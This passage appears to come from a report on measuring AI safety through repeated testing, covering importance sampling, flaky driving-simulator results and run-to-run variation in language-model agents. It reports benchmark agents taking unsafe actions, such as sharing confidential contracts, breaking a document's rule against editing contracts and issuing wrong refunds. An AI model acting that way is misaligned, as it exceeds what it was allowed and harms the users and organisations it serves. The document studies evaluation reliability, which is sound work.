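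weight = probability of the random outcomes in the original setting / their probability in the altered setting

In the ledge example, an agent that selects "stop" with five free cells left falls only if the environment repeats its previous move six times in a row. At a stickiness of 0.25, the probability of this is 0.25⁶, or 1 in 4,096. A test of 1,000 ordinary approaches would therefore have a 78% chance of showing no falls.

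Now raise the stickiness to 0.8 for the test. The probability of a fall becomes 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so 1,000 approaches contain about 262 falls. Each has a weight of (0.25/0.8)⁶ = 0.00093. The estimate is then

262 × 0.00093 / 1,000 = 0.000244

The weighted estimate is 1 in 4,096, which is the correct value, with a standard error of about 5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need around 1.5 million approaches for the same precision. Without the weights, the tester would report a failure probability of 26% and overstate the risk more than 1,000-fold.

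The altered setting must give every possible failure a reasonable chance of appearing. Suppose the same agent has another fault that causes a failure only when four consecutive changes of action all take effect immediately. This happens with probability 0.75⁴, or 32%, at a stickiness of 0.25, but only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, at 0.8. A test of 1,000 episodes at 0.8 would have a 20% chance of missing the fault. Each failure that did appear would have a weight of 198 and raise the estimate by about 20 percentage points. The method is correct on average over many tests, but a single test could badly understate the risk.

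Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose which starts to oversample. The best weighting multiplies each start's normal probability by the square root of its failure probability. A start that always leads to failure should therefore get ten times as much extra weight as one that fails 1% of the time, rather than 100 times. The square root is necessary because the tester controls the start but not the randomness that follows, so starts that fail only occasionally give less consistent results and need more runs.

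To estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three 95% of the time, the weighted method needed 750 episodes in the driving simulator, while ordinary sampling needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the weighted method needed 15,000 episodes and ordinary sampling 510,000. A reference estimate from 20 million ordinary humanoid episodes provided a check on the results.

If the predictor gives some dangerous starts too low a probability, the test will rarely include them and will often understate the risk. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary sampling and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes, and it would quickly expose a common fault like the one in the example above.

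Importance sampling also helps developers choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. In an evaluation with ordinary sampling, 36 of them never failed, which left no basis for choosing among those 36. With importance sampling, the weaker versions failed early, and the version chosen this way was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by ordinary sampling.

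## Repeated runs of the same driving test

Guided search and importance sampling need random outcomes that a tester can set and replay. Driving simulators often don't allow this. A tester can load the same road, traffic and agent, fix every seed, and see a safe drive in one run and a crash in the next. Most of the evidence comes from CARLA, a simulator built on the Unreal game engine.

### How identical inputs lead to different drives

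On each pass of its loop, a game engine reads the inputs, moves every object forward by one time step and draws the scene. In a driving test, the agent receives the scene as camera images and returns steering, throttle and brake commands for the next pass. Chance and colleagues describe several ways two runs of this loop can diverge.

If the engine bases each time step on how long the previous frame took to compute, the simulated physics depends on the machine's speed. Suppose a simple engine moves a car by its speed at the start of each step multiplied by the length of the step. A car that brakes from 10 metres per second, losing 5 metres per second every second, should stop after 10 metres. With steps of 0.05 seconds it stops after 10.25 metres, and with steps of 0.1 seconds after 10.5 metres. If the machine is busy and different steps lengthen in each run, the stopping distance varies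 between runs.

A fixed time step removes this cause, but the operating system can still schedule the engine's parallel tasks, or threads, in a different order from one run to the next. A sensor may record the traffic just before an update in one run and just after it in another. Graphics processors spread their work over many cores, which can finish in any order. Other programs compete for the same processors, so a heavier load interrupts the engine more often, at unpredictable moments.

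Rounding errors repeat exactly when calculations run in the same order, but a different order can give a different result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the order changes between runs, a car may end up in a slightly different position. The agent then sees a slightly different image and may steer differently, which changes the next image too.

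### How far the paths deviate

Chance and colleagues measured the effect at a T-junction in CARLA. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints, with no self-driving agent to react to small differences. The researchers used a fixed time step, ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times, and used other programs to load the processors to as much as 95% of capacity. The table gives the largest standard deviation in any road user's position at any moment:

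| Scenario | All runs | Load of 75% or less, up to the first collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

The researchers set a limit of 1 cm so that a test could distinguish a collision from a near miss. CARLA met this limit in every scenario only when they kept the load at or below 75% and ignored everything after the first collision. About five seconds after a car hit the pedestrian, the path of the second car, which was not involved in the collision, also began to vary.

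A standard deviation can hide rare outliers. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. If those three had deviated by exactly 10 cm, the standard deviation would have been 0.55 cm, well within the limit. With only 100 runs, a tester would have had a 74% chance of seeing no outliers.

### When the verdict changes

A difference of a few centimetres between runs matters to a safety test only if it changes the result. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) measured how often results change in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*. They cut the 25 routes of a standard CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each one ten times. They tested TransFuser++, a neural network that drives using a camera, a laser scanner and a speedometer. They kept its weights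 fixed and controlled its randomness, so they attribute any differences between runs to the simulator.

For each run, they counted violations of eight rules, such as not hitting other vehicles and not running red lights. The counts differed between runs in 40 of the 128 scenarios (31.3%). Of these 40, 28 had two different results, ten had three, one had four and one had five.

The 31.3% includes any scenario with, say, one collision in some runs and two in others, so it is not the share of scenarios that switched between pass and fail. But ten runs can also miss instability, because a scenario in which 5% of runs end differently has a 60% chance of producing the same result in all ten.

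The scenario with four results takes place at a four-way stop, where the agent meets a red car in its path. In one run, the agent gets through safely. In another, the two cars block each other and neither moves. In a third, the agent tries to pass and hits the red car. In a fourth, it gets stuck, holds up traffic, then pushes forward and hits the red car and a motorcyclist. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny differences in the vehicles' positions cause the different outcomes.

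In the scenario with five results, the variation comes instead from how CARLA measures collisions. A bug lets the car drive through a street barrier in every run. Its path looks the same each time, but CARLA reports anything from zero to five collisions, so some runs count as collision-free even though the car went through a barrier.

Across the 40 unstable scenarios, the number of collisions with other vehicles varied most between runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.30, roughly what a single collision in ten runs would produce. The average was 0.09 for time-outs, 0.07 for collisions with fixed objects and at most 0.04 for the other five rules. Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that testers can check many of the rules reliably in CARLA. The averages support this only weakly, because scenarios differ greatly. For red lights, the average is 0.03 but the maximum is 0.52, which means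 that in at least one scenario the agent ran a red light in about half of the runs.

The same researchers found no instability in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator. Each of the 200 scenarios gave the same result in all ten runs, down to the path of every vehicle. The researchers had to reset the environment explicitly before each scenario, because it did not initialise properly when several ran in sequence. The result shows that a driving simulator can be deterministic, but it does not explain why CARLA was not, because the MetaDrive scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists and the agent was a different, much simpler network.

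### Differences between agents and simulators

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared five set-ups. Three used CARLA and two used another simulator, BeamNG. For each set-up they generated 1,000 random tests and ran each ten times, except that they used only 100 tests for Transfuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++, because each run took 12 minutes. The table gives the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others:

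| Set-up | Stay in lane | Keep away from vehicles | Keep away from fixed objects | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in agent | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, one car alone on a single-lane road | 1% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

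Amini and colleagues conclude that BeamNG is more prone to flaky results than CARLA, but other differences between the tests may have contributed to this result. Each simulator used its own built-in agent, and the researchers could fix the traffic lights and the types of the other vehicles in CARLA but not in BeamNG.

The difference between Pylot and Transfuser is more informative, because both drove in CARLA with the same kinds of test. Pylot combines several networks with a conventional controller, while Transfuser uses one network for everything. Both always give the same output for the same input, but timing differences can change the images slightly, and both simulators add noise to every frame. Amini and colleagues think that Pylot's controller corrects the resulting errors and that Transfuser may pass them on to the steering. If so, a high rate of flaky tests is partly due to the agent.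 An agent that leaves its lane because of a barely visible change in the image might do the same on a real road.

### What repeats can detect

If a scenario crashes in 10% of runs, a single run misses the problem 90% of the time, and ten runs miss it 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. Other crash rates give these chances of seeing no crash:

| Crash rate per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
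| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | About 1 in a billion |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Running a scenario 29 times gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash if the crash rate is 10%. Doing this for 128 five-minute scenarios would take 13 days on one machine. CARLA can be much slower. In Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025), *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, the average scenario took about 13 minutes to run, and the longest took over two hours to simulate a few minutes of driving.

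Repeats are not always the best use of that time. Amini and colleagues gave an automated random search 1,000 tests for Pylot, first with one run per test and then with ten, recording the worst result. With one run each, the search found 19 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle. With ten, it found 66, but it needed 10,000 simulations. At the single-run rate, 10,000 different tests would have revealed about 190 failures. New scenarios are therefore better for finding failures, while repeats show how often a particular scenario fails. (The paper's counts for the two built-in agents are hard to reconcile with the shares in its other results, so the Pylot counts are the safer guide.)

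Recording the worst of ten runs also overstates the failure probability. In this example, 6.6% of tests failed at least once, but only 1.9% of individual runs failed.

#### Predicting flaky tests from one run

To reduce the need for repeated runs, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to identify flaky tests from each test's settings and the scores of a single run. The classifiers reached F1 scores of 85% for CARLA's autopilot, 82% for Pylot and 96% for BeamNG's built-in agent. The F1 score combines the share of flagged tests that are flaky with the share of flaky tests that the classifier flags. For Pylot, the classifier found 76% of the flaky tests.

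A test is "flaky" here if a score, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, varies noticeably between runs, even if the pass/fail verdict stays the same. A tester who wants to find tests whose verdict changes needs a different classifier.

In the Pylot search, a program that used classifiers to decide which tests to repeat needed 3,631 simulations instead of 10,000. It found worse driving than running each test once did, but not as bad as running every test ten times did. The 3,631 simulations don't include those used to train the classifiers. For training, the researchers had already run 1,000 tests ten times each for every combination of simulator and agent, and they warn that a classifier trained on one combination may not work for another.

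### Discarded tests and false alarms

Some testers discard flaky tests because they can't reproduce the results. This can remove the scenarios that account for the risk. Suppose an agent is safe in every run of 90 scenarios and crashes in half the runs of ten others. Its failure probability over the whole set is 5%. If the tester discards the ten flaky scenarios, the measured failure probability drops to zero.

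Rerunning only the failed tests can hide intermittent crashes. If a tester repeats each failed test once and records a failure only when the second run also fails, a scenario that crashes in 10% of runs has only a 1% chance of being recorded as a failure.

Counting every crash against the agent can cause the opposite error. Amini and colleagues watched videos of ten runs of each of 40 flaky tests in CARLA. In one test, the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11 others, vehicles moved erratically, for example by suddenly spinning in circles. In the remaining 28, the driving looked normal but the outcome varied. For example, the car hit another vehicle in some runs but not in others. The researchers would exclude only the physically impossible case and investigate the rest.

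That rule is sensible for finding faults, but estimating the failure probability takes more care with the erratic cases. Most of them occurred when CARLA's own autopilot was driving, so the software under test was part of the simulator. If a simulator fault makes a neighbouring car swerve into the agent, the crash may be weak evidence of how the agent would drive on a road. A tester can report the failure rate with and without such crashes and explain each exclusion. Passing runs need the same check, because a simulator fault can also hide a crash, as it did at the street barrier.

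### Comparing the remedies

The easiest way to reduce variation between runs is to fix the test's settings. Chance and colleagues recommend a fixed time step, fixed seeds, unchanged software versions and a limit on the machine's load. Giving the simulator priority over other programs also reduced the variation at 75% load, though not to the level of an otherwise idle machine. Binding the simulator to one processor core reduced it by only 2%, and Unreal's options for deterministic behaviour made no significant difference.

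These precautions are often not enough. Amini and colleagues fixed the seeds and made both simulators wait for the agent at every step, yet many verdicts still changed between runs. Foster and colleagues note that CARLA's pedestrians move randomly even with the same seed. If one pedestrian stands where another should appear, the second never enters the scene, and CARLA does not record how many pedestrians entered. Two runs with identical settings can therefore contain different numbers of pedestrians.

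Ending each run at the first collision, as Chance and colleagues suggest, is enough if any collision counts as a failure, but it loses information about severity. At the four-way stop, a test that ended when the agent hit the red car could miss the collision with the motorcyclist. If the settings do make a test fully deterministic, ten repeats produce the same episode ten times, so the tester has to vary something deliberately to learn more.

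Testers can repeat a test without access to the simulator's code. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend a trial before the main experiment, with at least 30 scenarios run ten times each, which takes about 25 hours. If some scenarios prove flaky, the tester should repeat every test where possible and compare the results statistically. The measured failure rate applies to the machine and load used in the tests, and may differ on another machine.

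Foster and colleagues offer an alternative to strictly controlled repeats for questions about averages, such as whether the model of car affects the number of violations. The tester draws a diagram of which variables influence which others, then uses it to correct for unwanted influences in existing test records. Because this method estimates an average effect, it cannot show whether a particular scenario is safe.

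#### Agreement between simulators

Repeating a test in one simulator can't reveal an error that the simulator makes every time. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for roads on which a lane-keeping agent fails in both of two simulators. On average, 70% of the failures this search found held across simulators, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator.

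This filters out many false alarms, but it can also filter out real failures. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of simple and detailed simulators on 592 scenarios. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for one agent and 62.3% for another, mostly because both simulators reported a safe drive. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. *SimFusion* also trained a classifier to predict agreement and skipped the detailed simulator where the classifier predicted a match. In a later check of a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the motorway tests failed in the detailed one.

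Agreement between two simulators is harder to interpret when results vary from run to run. If a scenario ends in a crash in 10% of runs in each simulator, and the runs are independent, running it once in each will produce two crashes only 1% of the time. Testers should compare failure rates from repeated runs instead of single results.

#### Shortening a failing test

Developers also need to reproduce a failure before they can find its cause. Delta debugging removes part of a failing test, checks whether the rest still fails, and repeats this until it can remove no more. If the outcome varies between runs, one run is not enough for this check. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) run a shortened test 30 times and compare how often and in what way it fails. A version that needs less computation screens shortened tests with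 one run and uses the 30 runs only for later confirmation.

The method was tested on lifts, a small rover that follows a track and a robot arm, not on road driving. The shortened tests reproduced the original failures more often than the full tests did. Using fewer runs per check saved time but could make the result less reliable. On one rover track, the process took two hours with ten runs per check and produced tests that reproduced the failure 56% of the time on average. With 30 runs per check, it took 3.3 hours and the average was 100%.

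A shortened test is useful for repairs, but its failure rate would overstate the risk of the full drive. The method rejects shortened versions that fail much less often than the full test but accepts versions that fail more often, so part of the increase in failure rate comes from this selection. Starting the rover just before the bend where it failed also leaves out the runs in which it would have reached that bend at a safer angle.

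### Does simulator noise resemble real traffic?

No two cars approach a real junction in exactly the same way, so some variation makes a test more realistic. If a shift of a few centimetres turns a safe drive into a crash, the agent was close to failing, and similar shifts will occur on real roads.

The variation in a simulator does not follow the pattern of real traffic. In the experiment by Chance and colleagues, simulated pedestrians on their own repeated their paths to within a trillionth of a metre, which no real pedestrian could do. The paths of simulated cars varied between runs by tens of centimetres after a collision.

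The crash rate from repeated runs can be far higher or lower than the rate in real traffic. Suppose an agent crashes only if another car is within one particular 10-centimetre stretch of road when the agent decides to go. If the scenario places that car at the edge of the stretch, a few centimetres of simulator noise could cause a crash in half of all runs. If the car in real traffic were equally likely to be anywhere along five metres of road, the crash rate there would be 2%. If the scenario places the car a metre away from the stretch, the same noise never causes a crash, however often the tester repeats the run.

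A flaky result can show a tester where to look for failures, but it is weaker evidence of how often they occur. At the four-way stop, a tester could follow up by sampling the red car's position and speed from traffic measurements and recording the seed for each sample. Running the agent once on each of several hundred samples would give a failure rate for a known distribution. The tester could then compare that distribution with traffic at the junctions where the agent will drive.

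## Repeated runs of language-model agents

The neural networks that drove in CARLA always gave the same output for the same input, so differences between runs came from the simulator. An agent built on a language model usually adds randomness of its own. The model writes text in small pieces called tokens. A program called the scaffold passes some of this text to tools, such as a command line or an email account, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. In a safety test, the tools operate on a simulated computer or workplace, and a second language model often plays the user.

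### Where the randomness enters

Most of the deliberate randomness comes from token sampling. The model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, and the software draws the next token with probability

Pr(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T), summed over all tokens j

T is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 and all others have negligible probability, the software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0, it always picks the token with the highest score.

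At any temperature above zero, every token has a nonzero probability, so any sequence of tokens is possible, including a command that deletes a database. As with an ε-greedy Atari agent, a worst-case claim can hold only if no output could lead to an unsafe state, for instance because the agent has no permission to delete anything. Many services discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which rules out some sequences, but too many remain to check them all.

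A temperature of 0 does not make the agent deterministic, because the inference engine, the software that runs the model, can compute slightly different token scores for the same input. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the order of additions, and therefore the rounding, can change with the processor schedule or the batch size, which is the number of requests the engine processes together. The batch size changes with the load on the server. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

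Tools and timing can make the same action produce different results. In *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), which studies agents that operate a graphical desktop, the effect of an action could depend on rendering delays, window focus or an unrelated dialog box. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues measured how much variation remained after they removed most of the model's own randomness. They ran three smaller models on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated desktop, at temperature 0 and with an inference engine whose results do not depend on the rest of the batch. One model, OpenCUA, solved 25.9% of tasks in an average run but only 18.0% in all three runs. The simulated computer is the most likely source of the remaining variation.

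The same study also tested cosmetic changes to the desktop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of tasks in all three runs when the desktop stayed the same, and 55.7% when two of the three runs used altered versions. These figures measure task success and not safety.

Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, between the set-ups with the most and the fewest resources. The benchmark's maintainers later recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which reduced timeouts. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and scores rose by up to 12 points after repairs. They also warn that environments drift between tests when outside software changes after a benchmark's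 release.

A simulated user adds randomness from its own sampling and makes its own mistakes. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of long business tasks, the simulated customer broke the rules of the exchange in 4 of 50 tasks, for example by giving several approvals at once. With revised instructions it broke them in none, although 50 clean tasks are still consistent with a rate of up to 5.8%. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a case where a user wanted a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files and another delivered only prompts for making them, but the simulated user approved of both to a similar degree. If a simulated user lets through harmful steps that real users would object to, the test overstates the risk.

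Finally, a grader can give different verdicts on the same run. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three language-model judges each assessed the safety of 84 agent runs three times. Each judge gave the same verdict all three times on 94.0% to 98.8% of the runs, depending on the judge. A consistent judge can still be wrong. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a language-model judge sometimes passed runs in which a rule-based check had detected an unsafe change, such as a leaked document.

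### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect of sampling, engine and tools on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark in which an agent tries to resolve 500 real software issues and automated tests grade the result. They ran each of the 12 combinations of three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 task runs, and measured only task success.

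The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation. Scores for Qwen3-32B with one of the scaffolds still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. At the typical level of variation, a tester would need about nine complete runs of each agent to reliably detect a difference of 2 points, and 36 for a difference of 1 point.

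Temperature can also change how well an agent performs. DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. A safety tester who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore be testing a different policy from the one developers deploy.

Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median first difference was at token 5 at a temperature of 1.0 and token 56 at 0. Each new token depends on the model's earlier output, so a small difference can grow. In one task involving a change to the web framework Django, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. One run continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other continued with "Let me check", searched a whole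 directory and succeeded.

### Success at least once and success every time

A benchmark's average can stay within a few points while the results of individual tasks change much more. Two measures capture this. For a given task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, then

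pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The benchmark's result is the average over its tasks. Because p is unknown, testers run each task m times, count the successes c and consider every possible group of k runs:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. Here that shortcut gives 0.8⁵, or 33%.

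DeepSWE-preview, with the scaffold used in its training, solved 34.4% of the SWE-Bench-Verified tasks on one try. In five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. On the other 37.4% that it solved at least once, it succeeded in some tries and failed in others. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would solve 88% at least once and 0.5% every time. If it either always or never solved each task, all three figures would be 34.4%. The actual results are between these extremes, with success depending heavily on chance for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

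Stronger agents vary as well. In the experiments by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, an agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of desktop tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% every time. In *GUI-HARVEST*, each task was run three times, and 11.8% to 20.4% of tasks, depending on the model, scored zero in some runs and above zero in others. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran 278 shorter interface tasks twice and found much more agreement, with 91.0% to 97.5% of tasks having the same result both times for four agents with browser tools. All of these results concern task success.

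To apply these measures to safety, a tester counts a run without a violation as a success. The chance of at least one violation in k runs is then 1 − pass^k. Pass@k is a poor measure of safety because a task with violations in four of five runs still passes.

### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, used a single number to describe how much of the variation in results comes from the tasks and how much from repeated runs. The intraclass correlation, a standard measure in psychology and medicine, is

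ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance of success rates between tasks, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. The ICC is 1 if every run of a task has the same result but results differ between tasks. It is 0 if every task has the same success probability, so results differ only by chance.

The researchers tested agents on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools such as web search, and FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. They ran most agents 64 times per question and used a language model to grade the answers for correctness, not safety. On the full GAIA set, the ICC ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On 50 FRAMES questions, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight agents.

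A higher ICC does not always mean that an agent is more repeatable. These are the results for the hardest GAIA level, with σ_w² calculated from the other figures:

| Agent | Success rate | ICC | Variance between questions, σ_b² | Variance between runs, σ_w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.043 |
| GPT-5 with search | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.160 | 0.094 |

The variance between runs more than doubled, but the ICC still rose because the variance between questions grew even faster. GPT-4o failed almost every question almost every time, so its results were fairly repeatable. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the higher ICC as an improvement in consistency, but they also recommend reporting the variance between runs alongside the ICC, which would prevent this misreading.

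### Two agents with the same violation rate

Suppose two agents, Slip and Stuck, each violate a rule in 1% of runs on average. Slip does so at random, with a probability of 1% on every task. Stuck always violates the rule on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for violations is 0 for Slip and 1 for Stuck.

A tester picks a task at random and runs it 100 times. The chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, for Slip. For Stuck it is 1%, because repeats add nothing unless the tester happened to pick one of the bad tasks. Other ways of spending the same 100 runs give different results:

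| Test | Chance of seeing a violation by Slip | Chance of seeing a violation by Stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random tasks, 1 run each | 63% | 63% |
| 10 random tasks, 10 runs each | 63% | 10% |
| 1 random task, 100 runs | 63% | 1% |

As in the driving tests, new tasks are the safer choice for finding violations, but a tester who runs each task only once can't tell the two agents apart. After finding a violation, the tester can usually tell which kind of agent it is by running that task a few more times, because Stuck will violate the rule again every time and Slip hardly ever will.

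The difference also matters in deployment. If 100 users each give an agent one task to perform 100 times, each agent will commit about 100 violations in total. Slip will affect about 63 users, most of them once or twice, while Stuck will affect one user on average, but 100 times. A developer could remove Stuck's risk by blocking the tasks on which it fails, if they are recognisable in advance. Slip has no such tasks to block, and anyone who wants a violation can keep trying until one occurs.

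Milletarì and Kundu give the general formula for the uncertainty of an average over M randomly chosen tasks with N runs each:

variance of the average = σ_b² / M + σ_w² / (N · M)

Running each task more times shrinks only the second term. In their simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error is 7.3 percentage points, but a tester who treated the 400 runs as independent would report 2.5. For the same reason, a bound on the violation rate should be based on the number of tasks, not the number of runs, as with repeated starts in a game.

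### Safety tests that repeat runs

The simplest safety evidence comes from testing whether chat models refuse or answer harmful requests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that this decision flipped between runs with different seeds at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. A single run put 7.6% of requests in the wrong category. These models used no tools, so the results do not show how often an agent would take a harmful action.

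#### BARC-Bench

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 110 ordinary requests in nine simulated workplaces, with five runs per task. In one task, a manager wants to meet an employee about poor performance. The agent may book the meeting but must not reveal its purpose on the company-wide calendar. A run counts as safe if the agent avoids every harmful action, even if it stops to ask the user for a decision.

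GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five runs on 72.7% of tasks, compared with 37.3% for Claude Fable 5.1. For two other agents, the published results also show how many tasks were unsafe every time:

| Agent | Safe in all five runs | Mixed | Unsafe in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% | 22.7% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 42.7% | 48.2% |

Gemini behaved more like Stuck, because most of its failures were on tasks where it was never safe. DeepSeek had nearly twice as many mixed tasks as Gemini, and would rank above it under the looser standard of at least one safe run per task.

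None of these figures is a violation rate per run. GPT-6 Astra had a violation on 30 of the 110 tasks, but each of those tasks could have had one to five unsafe runs, so its rate per run was between 5.5% and 27.3%.

The tasks are also harder than a random sample of office work. Li, Luu and colleagues selected them because an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed them, so the results probably overstate the risk in everyday use. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the runs. In a check of 300 runs, it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90.0% of the time. Because an agent must be judged safe on all five runs to pass a task, false alarms add up. If a grader wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs at random, a perfectly safe agent would pass only 77% of tasks. Missed violations would make agents look safer than they are.

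#### ClawsBench

For *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built simulated email, chat, calendar, document and file services and restored them to the same state before each run. To avoid randomness in grading, they had a program compare the databases before and after each run. They ran 44 tasks, 24 of them about safety, five times under each of 33 combinations of model, scaffold and instructions. After infrastructure failures, 7,224 usable runs remained.

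With full instructions, agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of the safety runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 23% of its safety runs on the OpenClaw scaffold. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 8% to 40%, because the researchers treated the tasks as independent rather than the 120 runs. Treating every run as independent would have given an interval of about 15% to 31%, which is too narrow.

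Some violations occurred in every run of a task, while others occurred in only some runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the Gemini CLI scaffold shared confidential contracts in all ten runs of one task in which it had instructions for the services. In another task, a legal review document prohibited changes to contracts until the client had been notified. GLM-5 on OpenClaw violated this rule in 67% of runs, while most other agents did so in 15% to 56%.

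Five runs per task are enough to estimate a rough average over many tasks, but too few to judge a single task. If a task shows no violations in five runs, its violation probability could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Li, Choe and colleagues compared their results with a pilot that ran 40 of the tasks 30 times each under the same conditions. The average score differed by more than 0.3 on six tasks, on a scale from −1 to 1.

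#### Agents that never reach the danger

The same experiment shows how an incapable agent can look safe. When agents on OpenClaw had no instructions for the services, they took unsafe actions in only 0% to 4% of safety runs. Many gave up within three steps, which left them little chance to do anything unsafe.

*OpenAgentSafety* tries to correct for this by counting only runs that reached a point where the agent could do harm. Of those runs, between 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 73% (o3-mini) were unsafe. Between 35% and 49% of tasks failed before that point, for example because the agent could not log in. If an agent failed to reach that point in 40% of runs and acted unsafely in 49% of the rest, its violation rate over all runs would be about 29%. That lower figure describes the agent as it is now, but it would understate the risk once a better model or a more reliable login system let the agent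 get further.

#### Simulated customers and faulty tools

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on τ-bench, in which an agent handles refunds and bookings for a simulated customer. They used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors, and ran each task five times. They set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it. A language-model judge checked whether the agents followed four rules, such as verifying the customer's identity and charging the correct amount.

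Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The newest models had markedly fewer violations, and serious ones were rare. Even for these models, whether an agent completed a given task varied considerably from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

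The researchers also varied the environment by injecting tool faults, such as timeouts and authentication errors, with a probability of 20%, changing data formats and rewording the instructions. Most models coped well with the faults and format changes, but many scored lower when the instructions were reworded. These comparisons measured only task success, so they do not show whether an agent is more likely to break a rule when its tools fail.
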